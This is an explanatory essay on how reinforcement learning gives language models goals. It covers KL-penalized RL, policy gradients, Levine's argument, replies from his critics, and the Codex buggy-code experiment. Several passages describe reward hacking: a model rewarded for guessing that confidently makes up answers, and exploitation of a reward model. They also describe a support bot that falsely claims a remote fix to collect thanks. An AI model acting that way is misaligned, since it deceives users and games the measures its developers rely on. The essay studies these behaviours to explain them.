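# Reinforcement learning as a way to give language models goals beyond predicting the next token

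## What prediction trains and what reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, a scoring rule gives those actions a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more probable. Developers usually apply RL to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after training them to predict text using a very large body of human writing. RL then moves the model toward outcomes that prediction training does not specifically target, such as replies that people approve of, correct answers to mathematics problems or programs that pass their tests.

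People often describe this second stage as giving the model a goal. Whether the description is right depends on what each stage optimizes.

### The next-token loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. Next-token prediction is training that raises the probability of the token that actually did follow. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the loss, the quantity that training lowers, for a text w₁, …, w_T as

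L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each actual token adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token given probability 0.01 adds 4.61. A model with only this training is called a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model with the same loss on chosen examples of the behaviour they want.

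If p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's distribution, the average loss, E[−log p̂(x)] over texts x drawn from p, equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖p̂). The entropy depends only on the training text, so the model cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far p̂ is from p, and it is zero only when p̂ = p. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the training distribution, including both its good and bad answers.

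Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, and 70% of the answers after it repeat a popular mistake while 30% are right. A model that assigns a probability of 70% to the mistake and 30% to the right answer has an average loss of 0.61 per answer. A model that assigns 1% to the mistake and 99% to the right answer has an average loss of 3.23. The second model is more truthful but predicts the text less accurately, so further training on the same text would pull it back toward 70% and 30%.

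Real base models do not reach that minimum because, as Kalai and colleagues note, an exact match would take too much data. This shortfall does not make them accurate, since they can repeat factual errors in their training text and also make errors of their own where the text is correct. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that a base model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because no pattern in the data lets it infer an arbitrary date.

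The distribution is conditional on the preceding text, so a user can improve the answers by writing a prompt that resembles the opening of a careful document. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, observe that finding such prompts takes considerable trial and error. The prompt changes only which part of the distribution the model draws on, and the loss still has no term for whether the answer worked.

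### Writing text as a series of decisions

RL needs states, actions and rewards, and text generation supplies them without any change to the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished output as one episode, or trajectory. Each action appends its token to the state. The model's next-token probabilities serve as the policy, the rule for choosing the next action. The model receives a reward at the end, after it produces a marker that closes its turn.

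Developers choose where a task ends. In dialogue, single-step RL treats one reply as the whole task, while multi-step RL optimizes a sequence of replies for a later outcome. The terms have a different meaning in offline RL, which learns from recorded data without new interaction during training. There, a single-step method improves on the recorded behaviour once, and a multi-step method does so repeatedly.

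Two further quantities help when the reward comes late. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given point in the text. The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to be than the average action at that point. (A Q-function estimates the total reward after a particular action, so the advantage is the Q-value minus the value.)

*Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach and Zhang, 2025), a set of tutorial notes, compares the objectives of supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised learning trains a policy π to maximize the average of log π(a|s) over a dataset of states s and actions a that people took. RL maximizes the average total reward over trajectories that π itself produces, so its objective is defined without a dataset.

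In practice, models still need human text because there are so many possible outputs. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at around 10⁴ words and a sentence at 10 to 30 words, which makes between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible sentences. They could not get RL to converge in a reasonable time from a random starting policy. Training the model to predict human text beforehand narrows the search to something like language.

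### Reward with a price on drifting away

Suppose training maximized only E[R], the average reward of the model's outputs. If one output had the highest reward, the best policy would produce that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point this out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and add that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent or less varied.

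The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of the starting model π₀:

maximize E[R] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here KL(π‖π₀) is the average, over outputs y from the new model, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where x is the prompt. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this objective covers both main uses of RL on language models, which differ only in where R comes from. In one, R comes from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. In the other, R is a verifiable reward, computed by a check such as running a test or comparing the output with a known answer, so no person has to judge each output.

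A few lines of calculus give the optimum, following the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Fix the prompt, treat the probability of each output as a variable, and use a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

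π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(R(y)/β)

The optimum is the starting model with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

If the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then at β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the weight of every right answer by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the wrong answers unchanged. The weights are then 1.48 for right and 0.8 for wrong, so the optimum is right about 65% of the time. At β = 0.25 the factor is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the share rises to about 93%. The optimum at β = 0.5 stops short of 100% because the added KL penalty would exceed the added reward. A model that was always right, and otherwise as close as possible to the base model, would have a KL divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.61 and a score of 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 ≈ 0.195. The base model scores 0.2, and the 65% optimum scores 0.41.

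The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Networks rarely assign exactly zero to any token, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. A right answer that starts at one in a billion is still below one in ten million after being multiplied by the factor of 54.6. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) concludes that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce them. However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on easier problems may raise the probability of a right answer to a harder one.

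The reweighting also keeps the right answers in the same proportions to one another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. He doubts that real training reaches this optimum, because it is limited to the distributions the network can represent. His toy example has five possible answers, three of them right. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's mix of right answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy scores higher when β is small enough, below about 0.06 in his example. Concentrating probability on one answer in this way can raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

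Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training on rule-based rewards that succeeded without it. Without the penalty, the formula for π* no longer describes the target, although the model still starts from π₀ and can learn only from what it samples.

Korbak and colleagues take the algebra further and question whether RL is the right description of the procedure. Maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the model and π*, so the procedure amounts to Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this view, it fits a distribution, as prediction does. The equivalence is exact and explains why the penalty preserves fluency. But the two stages still differ in the way that matters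 for goals, because π* exists only once somebody has specified R, whereas prediction fits a distribution that people's writing already had.

One measure of the shift is calibration, or how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and the same model after RL is noticeably less so. One would expect this once training stops rewarding accurate probabilities, though the plots cover only one model, from 2023.

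### The policy gradient

Nobody computes π* by listing every possible output. Training moves toward it by sampling, and the rule for doing so, the policy gradient, turns out to be a close relative of next-token training. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters is the sum over outputs of R(y)·∇π(y). Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), this equals the average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over the model's own samples. The two stages therefore step in these directions:

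- prediction: the average of ∇log π(y) over texts y that people wrote
- RL: the average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over texts y that the model wrote

The term ∇log π(y) is the sum of the next-token gradients over the tokens of y. Davis and Recht conclude that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning on examples generated by the model being trained. When correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, the update is ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers. Eysenbach and Zhang derive nearly the same loop (sample, weight by reward, maximize likelihood, repeat) from probability theory and stress that it is not a heuristic for filtering data.

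Most implementations subtract a baseline from the reward. If the model answers the question above ten times and is right twice, the average reward is 0.2. With that average as the baseline, each right answer gets a weight of +0.8 and each wrong one −0.2. The right answers become more probable and the wrong ones less so, whereas next-token training gives every text in its corpus the same positive weight. Ranzato and colleagues show that, for a single word, the gradient at the output layer has the same form as in prediction, except that the target is the sampled word and the gradient is multiplied by the difference between reward and baseline.

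A reward given at the end of an output doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. The simplest method gives every token the same credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the standard method for learning from human preferences, uses a value function to estimate an advantage for each token. It also removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value in one update. Other algorithms, such as GRPO, assign credit differently. Davis and Recht find that for right-or-wrong rewards, several popular methods perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, and they see no general reason to prefer one function over another.

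RL updates the model in nearly the same way as prediction, but it raises the probability of text that the model wrote and that scored well, rather than text that people wrote. Each new round of samples comes from the updated model, so an answer that was rare in the training text can become common over many rounds.

### Early uses in translation and summarization

Researchers were training text generators this way well before chatbots. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook, criticized next-word training for two reasons. The model learns only to continue human text, but in use it must continue its own text, including its mistakes. Also, the loss scores single words, while researchers judged translations and summaries by BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping word sequences between the output and a human reference. They trained small recurrent networks on next-word prediction first,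 then switched to RL a few words at a time, starting from the end of the sentence, with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. The BLEU score for translation from German rose from 17.74 to 20.73, and the ROUGE score for headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22. Snell and colleagues list further work on such tasks from 2016 to 2018. The KL penalty came from control theory, and Dymetman credits Ziegler and colleagues with adopting it in 2019 for fine-tuning language models, with human preferences as the reward.

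Early results showed that RL could improve the metric used as the reward while worsening a closely related one. When the headline model was trained with ROUGE as the reward, it scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained on prediction alone. With BLEU as the reward, it scored 9.32. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, mentions a 2016 translation project in which RL improved BLEU scores but not human judgments of the output.

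### Intended, rewarded and learned goals

Readers of those translations wanted good translations, but the reward counted matching word sequences. The intended goal is what the designers want, the rewarded goal is what the reward scores, and the learned goal is what the trained model pursues in new situations. "Giving a model a goal" can refer to any of the three.

The rewarded goal can differ from the intended one without anyone meaning it to. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about a birthday, and a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the best policy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the tests developers use to compare models, but it applies equally to a training reward. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing earns −0.6 on average,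 so admitting ignorance becomes the better policy. Nobody wanted the model to confidently make up answers, but the first scoring rule rewarded it for doing so. This is a mild instance of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that does not achieve the intended goal.

Reward models can have the same problem, because a network that predicts human preferences is only a proxy for them. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The KL penalty limits this exploitation but does not correct the proxy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the proxy reward gained at a given distance from the starting model, but not the true reward.

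The learned goal is harder to identify because the mathematics above does not determine it. The formula for π* gives the best behaviour on the training prompts, but it does not specify the behaviour on other prompts or what inside the network produces it. For example, a support model might receive a reward of 1 when the customer marks the problem as solved. If customers clicked "solved" during training exactly when the problem was solved, a model that aims to fix problems and a model that aims to get clicks would earn identical rewards. This is not reward hacking, since every reward came with a real repair. The two models would behave differently only later, when a soothing reply would be enough to make a customer click "solved".

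A third model might have no goal and have only learned phrases and routines that correlated with reward in the training conversations. A rising reward curve is consistent with all three possibilities. Distinguishing them requires testing the model in situations where repairs, clicks and familiar routines no longer occur together.

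## Levine's argument that prediction leaves out success

In December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sergey Levine argued in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that guessing what a person would have typed is a different problem from completing a task. Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, works on robots that learn from data and from trial and error. He proposed treating conversation as he treats robot control, as a series of actions chosen for their consequences. On 16 January 2023, he also discussed ChatGPT, human feedback and offline RL in TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2023*. He returned to the argument in a long interview with Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht of the AI company Imbue, published on 1 March 2023. The three probably spoke in December, since Albrecht mentions Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a paper from that month, as brand new.

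### A model of what people type

Levine starts from the failures of the language models of 2022, which sometimes lacked common sense, gave offensive replies, and were easily talked out of their instructions by users. Levine preferred the explanation that prediction was the wrong problem to train them on, rather than that they were too small or had too little training data.

Levine writes that a language model models people, or more literally the keys that people press at a computer. Given a mathematics problem, it assigns a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often. The objective therefore does not reward success, and it adds no extra penalty for a mistake that people would have made too. Levine compares such a model to an architect so busy making the columns look authentically Greco-Roman that he neglects whether the building will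 stand.

"Typed less often" can't mean a simple count. A model can favour the right product of two five-digit numbers even if nobody has ever typed it, because the products that people did type mostly follow the rules of multiplication. A right answer gains probability by fitting the patterns in human writing, and many of those patterns exist because people described the world correctly.

A model's most probable answer can also be more accurate than the typical person's, without any RL, when people make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of the people who answer a question get it right, and the other 60% are split among twenty different mistakes at 3% each. A model that reproduces those proportions is right 40% of the time, but a user who always takes its most probable answer is right every time. If instead 70% of people make the same mistake, as in the earlier example for the next-token loss,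 the most probable answer is wrong every time.

In the Imbue interview, Levine said that purely supervised training gives at best an emulation of human behaviour. The scattered mistakes show that this is too strong if it means the behaviour of one typical person. His main premise still holds, because in both cases the most probable answer is the one that the most people gave, though it is right in one case and wrong in the other.

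### Learning and planning

Qiu asked Levine whether developers could reach general intelligence by building larger language models and adding things on. Levine thought that size alone would not be enough, even for tasks that involve only language. In his view, a system needs to learn patterns from data and also to plan, by which he means any computation that uses those patterns to find good actions instead of average ones.

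This is a broad sense of "plan". It covers thinking several steps ahead, but it also covers RL, which does the work in advance and stores the result in the policy. Levine takes the usage from Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which scale with computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. People often cite that essay as a case for bigger models and more data. Levine's complaint is that they haven't read it closely, since Sutton recommends learning and planning. (Sutton's own word for the second is "search", as in the summary he gives in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026.)

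Planning can happen during training, when an algorithm learns a value function and adjusts the policy to it, or when the model is used. Levine gives the example of a customer whose graphics driver has stopped working. The developer keeps an ordinary predictive model and uses it to find the next message that makes it most probable that the customer will end by writing "thank you so much" because the driver works. Suppose h is the conversation so far, u is a possible next message and S is that ending. Imitation samples u from p(u|h), the probability that a technician would send it, whereas planning picks the u with the highest p(S|h,u). One language model can estimate both probabilities because the customer's closing message is also text.

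Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a support firm's records look like this:

| Technician's first message | How often technicians send it | How often the driver ends up working |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the driver | 60% | 30% |
| Restart the computer | 30% | 20% |
| Which operating system do you have? | 10% | 80% |

A model that imitates the technicians fixes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 32% of the drivers. A planner always asks about the operating system and fixes 80%. The evidence that this question works was in the records, but the imitating model asks it only 10% of the time because that is how often the technicians asked it.

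The 80% figure depends on the assumption that the question made the difference. If only the best technicians ask it, some of the success came from what they did next, and a weaker system that copies the question will fix fewer drivers. Levine describes RL as a matter of counterfactuals, or questions about what would have happened after a different action, and he warns that data isn't enough to answer all of them. For example, records of cars that always stayed on the road don't show what happens to a car that swerves into a ditch.

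In Levine's account, the language model provides knowledge of people and RL provides the goal. He suggests two ways to combine them. A system could plan what to say by using the language model to predict how the other person would answer each possible utterance, or it could use the model's internal representations as the starting point for a value function. Levine notes that a value function is itself a predictive model, so he objects only to predicting what people will type without also predicting what will result from it.

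### Preferences and intentions

ChatGPT already used RL, with rewards based on human preferences. Levine called this a great step in the right direction but substantially different from the use of RL he had in mind. His evidence was that ChatGPT, in December 2022, almost never asked a clarifying question.

In the podcast he traced this to single-step RL. Helping someone reinstall a graphics driver takes several steps, and the helper has to ask which operating system the person uses and whether they have run a diagnostic. These questions don't fix anything by themselves, but they make a better answer possible two turns later. An algorithm that scores each reply on its own has no direct way to credit them for that.

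One-step preferences can still reward good questions if the raters who compare replies foresee where a question leads. The raters then do the planning, and the model can learn only as much of it as they foresee. Levine wanted the reward to come from the outcome itself. Recommendation engines already learn this way, from users' clicks rather than from stated preferences. He imagined a tutor whose reward is the student's score on an exam after the lesson.

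Levine also claimed that satisfying preferences does not by itself produce agents that exceed people at particular tasks. This is plausible for long interactions, where a rater can't tell from one message how things will turn out, but weaker for tasks that are easier to judge than to do. For example, a reader can often pick the better of two proofs without being able to write either, and training on such choices could make a model better than its raters at writing proofs.

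In the same interview, Levine cared more about the number of steps than about whether a human gives the reward. Albrecht asked about *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model supplies the feedback in place of human raters, and suggested it might be an alternative to offline RL. Levine answered that it was offline RL in a very thin disguise. He preferred it to human feedback because it can keep improving as developers add computation, but he thought a multi-step version would be even better.

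When Levine writes that RL provides "intentionality", he means that the algorithm selects actions to achieve a goal that someone has specified. This is the rewarded goal described earlier, and his argument doesn't show that the trained model pursues the same goal in new situations.

### The misuse and the difficulties he foresaw

An accurate model of people is useful to anyone who wants something from them. Levine pointed out that people persuade, influence and deceive each other as well as exchange information. He did not think this was always bad. For example, a tutor may let a pupil believe that a lesson is more interesting than it is, and a technician may talk a customer into sticking with a tedious repair. But a bot could directly optimize people's responses for advertising, sales or disinformation, and he expected RL to make bots significantly more effective at this than prediction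 alone would.

A bot can deceive customers without a malicious developer. Levine listed support that aims to resolve the customer's problem among the benefits of RL, and added in brackets "or at least the customer's belief that their issue has been resolved". The planner in the driver example maximizes the probability of a thank-you message. If the reply "I have fixed this remotely, please restart tomorrow" earned thanks 90% of the time and repaired nothing, the planner would choose it over the useful question, which earned thanks 80% of the time. Levine hoped for a field of "dialogue bot forensics" to work out a bot's aims from its conversation. It might borrow from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. He admitted this research was still somewhat hypothetical.

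He also acknowledged that the technical programme had far to go. Much of a conversation's state lies in the two speakers' private thoughts, and he did not know how well existing algorithms would handle that at large scale. He saw data as a more pressing problem, because RL can need impractical amounts of interaction, which is why he wanted to use recorded human conversations for training. ILQL, the offline method he and his colleagues had developed for this, had worked with tens of thousands of interactions, but some tasks might have only a handful of complete recorded dialogues.

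In the podcast, he added that algorithms for learning value functions are harder to use than supervised learning. They train a network to match targets computed partly from the network's own estimates, so a little noise in those estimates can grow until they are only noise.

As one solution, Levine considered using RL from the start, in place of next-token pretraining. He had already suggested this in an October 2021 essay, which is listed in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*. In the essay's title, he called RL a foundation for scalable self-supervised learning.

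### Whether a prompt can supply the aim

In the Imbue interview, Albrecht replied to Levine that developers might get by with simple planning in language, such as having the model reason step by step, combining several attempts, or asking it what it would do next. On this view, the aim doesn't have to come from a training reward, because the user states it in the prompt.

Levine called the hypothesis perfectly reasonable, and his only doubt was about engineering. He thought clever prompting might be too complicated, and that a good RL or planning method might turn out to be simpler and more general. He accepted that prompts can help, and he mentions in his essay that programmers got better code by opening with "I am an expert Python coder".

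The support firm's figures show what such a prompt can and can't do. Suppose the prompt makes the model write as technicians wrote in conversations that ended well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each first message becomes

p(u|h,S) = p(u|h)·p(S|h,u) / p(S|h)

The model then recommends reinstalling the driver 56% of the time, restarting 19% and asking about the operating system 25%. It fixes about 41% of the drivers, which is better than 32% but far short of 80%. Asking for success selects the conversations that went well, but most of those also began with "reinstall the driver", because nearly every technician started that way.

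A more elaborate prompt could have the model list the possible messages, estimate how each would turn out and choose the best. If the estimates were accurate, this would reach the full 80%. But it would also count as planning at the time of use under Levine's definition. So the reply is an objection to the need for RL, but not to the need for planning. The remaining dispute is whether the model's estimates are good enough and whether a prompt can get the model to use them reliably.

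### Modelling the goals of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models*, by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, came out the same month as Levine's essay and amounts to a more theoretical reply, though it doesn't address the essay. People write documents to achieve things, so to predict how a document continues, it helps to work out who is probably writing and what they believe and want. Andreas argues that language models infer these properties from the context, and that the properties then shape the text the models generate, much as a writer's intentions shape what they write. He surveys experiments that found signs of this even in the error-prone models of the time.

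Levine hardly relies on the premise that Andreas rejects, that text alone can teach a model nothing about purpose. Levine expects a language model to represent things like a customer's mood, since mood helps predict what the customer will type, and his proposal depends on the model knowing what people want. Andreas concludes that language models could serve as building blocks for systems that act intentionally, which is close to Levine's view.

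Andreas shows how goals can be present in a predictor, while Levine objects that prediction doesn't favour any of them. If a model can represent a technician who is determined to fix a device driver, then generating text from that representation already looks like pursuing a goal, even without RL. But which writer's goal the model adopts depends on the context. After a careful question on an expert forum, the next message most likely comes from someone who wants to help, whereas after an exchange of insults it most likely comes from someone who wants to win. A base model continues both equally well, and nothing in its loss favours the helpful writer when the context points to the other one.

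### Whether imitation limits ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He was also not replying to Levine, and he disputes a different premise, the common assumption that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

A web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model predicting the page from left to right would have to factor each product, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large primes on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this, and uses the example only to show that a predictor's ability isn't capped at the author's level. Scientific papers are a more realistic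 example. A scientist writing a results section can read the measurements off an instrument, but a model has to work them out from the preceding text.

Yudkowsky's argument bears on Levine's claim in the podcast that RL was the only way to get above human behaviour. If Yudkowsky is right, prediction rewards some superhuman abilities wherever the text records facts that its authors didn't have to work out. A user could prompt the model to use such an ability, for instance by typing a new product of primes in the format of the web page and letting the model fill in the factors.

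However, prediction rewards the ability only where it helps to match the text. If a student's forum post contains a product and a wrong attempt at its factors, a model that can find the true factors should still give the student's error more probability. Yudkowsky therefore rebuts the idea of a ceiling on what prediction could teach, but not Levine's premise that the loss doesn't reward being right as such. Experiments are needed to find out how often the best prediction differs from the right answer in practice.

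### Whether the objective settles what the system is

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objects to the conclusion, often drawn from arguments like Levine's, that a language model is "just a next-token predictor." In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that this description confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

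Alexander's main comparison is with evolution, which shaped humans for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. He then turns to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child doing a sum is not trying to predict the teacher.

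For language models, Levine cites interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings. A team at Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates these curves to compare one quantity with another. Although the task is next-token prediction, the network does not perform it by looking up which token usually comes next.

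Levine's claim is about incentives, so it could hold even if Alexander is right that a system rewarded only for prediction may still really think. A network might add exactly as a careful person does, but prediction training would still teach it to give a wrong sum where the context suggests a careless writer. The training objective affects when the network uses its method for addition, even if it doesn't determine how the method works.

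Cognitive scientists often separate these questions using levels of analysis, a scheme from David Marr's work on vision. At the computational level, they ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the system approximates that solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to AI and places the training objective at the computational level. The objective helps explain a model's behaviour as aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly, without describing their muscles. Levine's claim is also at the computational level, while Alexander's helices belong to a lower one.

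Alexander's point also challenges an assumption that Levine's argument makes easy, that a model trained for success will be preoccupied with success. If training on prediction doesn't produce a mind preoccupied with prediction, then training on resolved support tickets doesn't necessarily produce one preoccupied with resolving tickets. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution optimized his brain for reproduction.

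### Sutton's stronger claim

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, holds a stronger view than Levine. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens as they arrive doesn't influence them. He sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so in his view a system without a goal behaves but isn't intelligent.

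From this he concludes that human text is the wrong place to begin. Patel made the usual argument for starting there, which is that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and RL can build on those. Sutton denied that imitation provides any prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is a first guess about something that can turn out true or false, and in his view the language-model framework doesn't define the right thing to say, so there is nothing to guess about. RL does define the right action, as the one that gets reward.

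Sutton's objection proves less than he thinks. Once a developer adds a reward, there is a fact about which replies earn it, and the base model's probabilities can serve as a first guess about those replies even though nobody had chosen the reward when the base model was trained. The formula for π* given earlier uses the probabilities this way. Sutton made an exception for mathematics when Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that developers in some way give it that goal. He thought the empirical world was different because its consequences have to be learned, whereas mathematics is closer to standard planning with known rules.

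Sutton and Levine disagree most directly about whether a language model predicts other people's replies. Sutton says it has no prediction of what a person will say back to it. Levine's proposal assumes that it does, and on this narrow point he is right, because conversations in the training text include both speakers and a base model computes probabilities for both speakers' words. When Patel objected that one can ask a model what the user will say, Sutton explained that a system that really predicts is surprised when it is wrong, and changes as a result. A language model in use doesn't adjust its weights after an unexpected reply.

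Patel later tried to narrow the gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast by describing imitation learning as RL with a very short horizon, in which an episode lasts one token. The two are similar but not identical. Suppose the next word is "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, and a model earns a reward of 1 whenever the word it picks matches the text. The model would maximize that reward by always picking "yes", but it would minimize the next-token loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. Both objectives measure agreement with existing text, so neither involves the effect on the world that Sutton requires of a goal.

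By 2026 Sutton was putting more weight on the lack of learning during use. In the Sequoia Capital interview he complains that a language model's weights never change while it talks to people. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, says they have no quarrel with pretraining or with further training before release. They mainly object to stopping there. Sutton now counts language models as both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, since they used enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite stock of human writing. If developers removed that dependence and let a model keep learning from rewards, he would have less reason to object to starting with text, although he still expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those built on human knowledge.

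### What Levine kept and what he changed

Levine returned to the subject in the June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, asking why next-token prediction on text has produced such capable systems while prediction on video has not. One might have expected the reverse, since video shows the physical world directly.

His answer builds on the idea from 2022 that a language model models people. Levine suggests that language models may have acquired their mind-like abilities by copying the results of human thought from text, a process he compares to a very indirect scan of human brains. If so, the models need not learn the way minds do, even though they acquired these abilities through a simple algorithm. They would have skipped the step of working out how the world behaves from observing it, a shortcut that video models don't have.

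Levine credited language models with more in 2025 than he had in 2022. In 2022 he described a model of the keys that people press, which RL could use to get things done in conversation. In 2025 he described a crude copy of human cognitive processes. He thereby conceded more to prediction but also stated its limits more sharply, because a copy of this kind has some products of human learning without the method that produced them. Three months later Sutton told Patel nearly the same thing, that language models mimic people and that it is the people who have a model of the world. But Sutton wants to start again from experience, while Levine had proposed in 2022 to use the imitation inside an RL system.

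Levine has meanwhile turned to robots. *Sergey Levine : 自律型 AI ロボットの実現* (2025), a Japanese digest, made with AI, of his September 2025 interview with Patel, describes the work of Physical Intelligence, which he co-founded to build general-purpose models for robots. It lists continual learning of physical tasks among the main challenges. Levine had earlier told Imbue that text would not be enough for such machines, because a language model can work out that the milk is probably in the fridge and the fridge in the kitchen, but it can't tell the robot how to move its fingers.

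## Codex and other tests of prediction against correctness

If the prediction objective doesn't reward success, as Levine argues, a language model should sometimes write a worse answer than it could, because the worse answer fits the preceding text better. More than a year before his essay, OpenAI looked for this effect in Codex, a family of models that write computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured whether the models wrote worse code after being shown buggy code.

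### Codex and the buggy examples

OpenAI made Codex by taking GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and continuing their next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, 164 short programming problems they wrote. Each problem describes a function and comes with tests that run the model's code and check what it returns. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

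The bug experiment used 158 of these problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. Programs with such bugs often run without an error message but return wrong answers. Before the problem the model had to solve, each prompt showed three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.

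Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote correct code less often after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap grew with model size. Adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex did significantly worse than with correct ones.

This behaviour is necessary for accurate prediction. Suppose half the files on GitHub come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 5% of their functions, and half come from careless ones, who put a bug in 40%. The first function in a file then has a 22.5% chance of containing a bug. If the first three functions are correct, the author is probably careful, and the chance of a bug in the next one falls to 12%. If all three are buggy, the author is almost certainly careless, and the chance rises to 40%. A model that assigned a lower chance after three buggy functions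 would predict the file less accurately.

These invented figures rank the three conditions in the same order as the experiment did, and they may also explain why the gap grew with model size. A model has to be good at spotting bugs to match its own code to them, so a small model that can't tell buggy functions from correct ones would stay at 22.5% in every condition.

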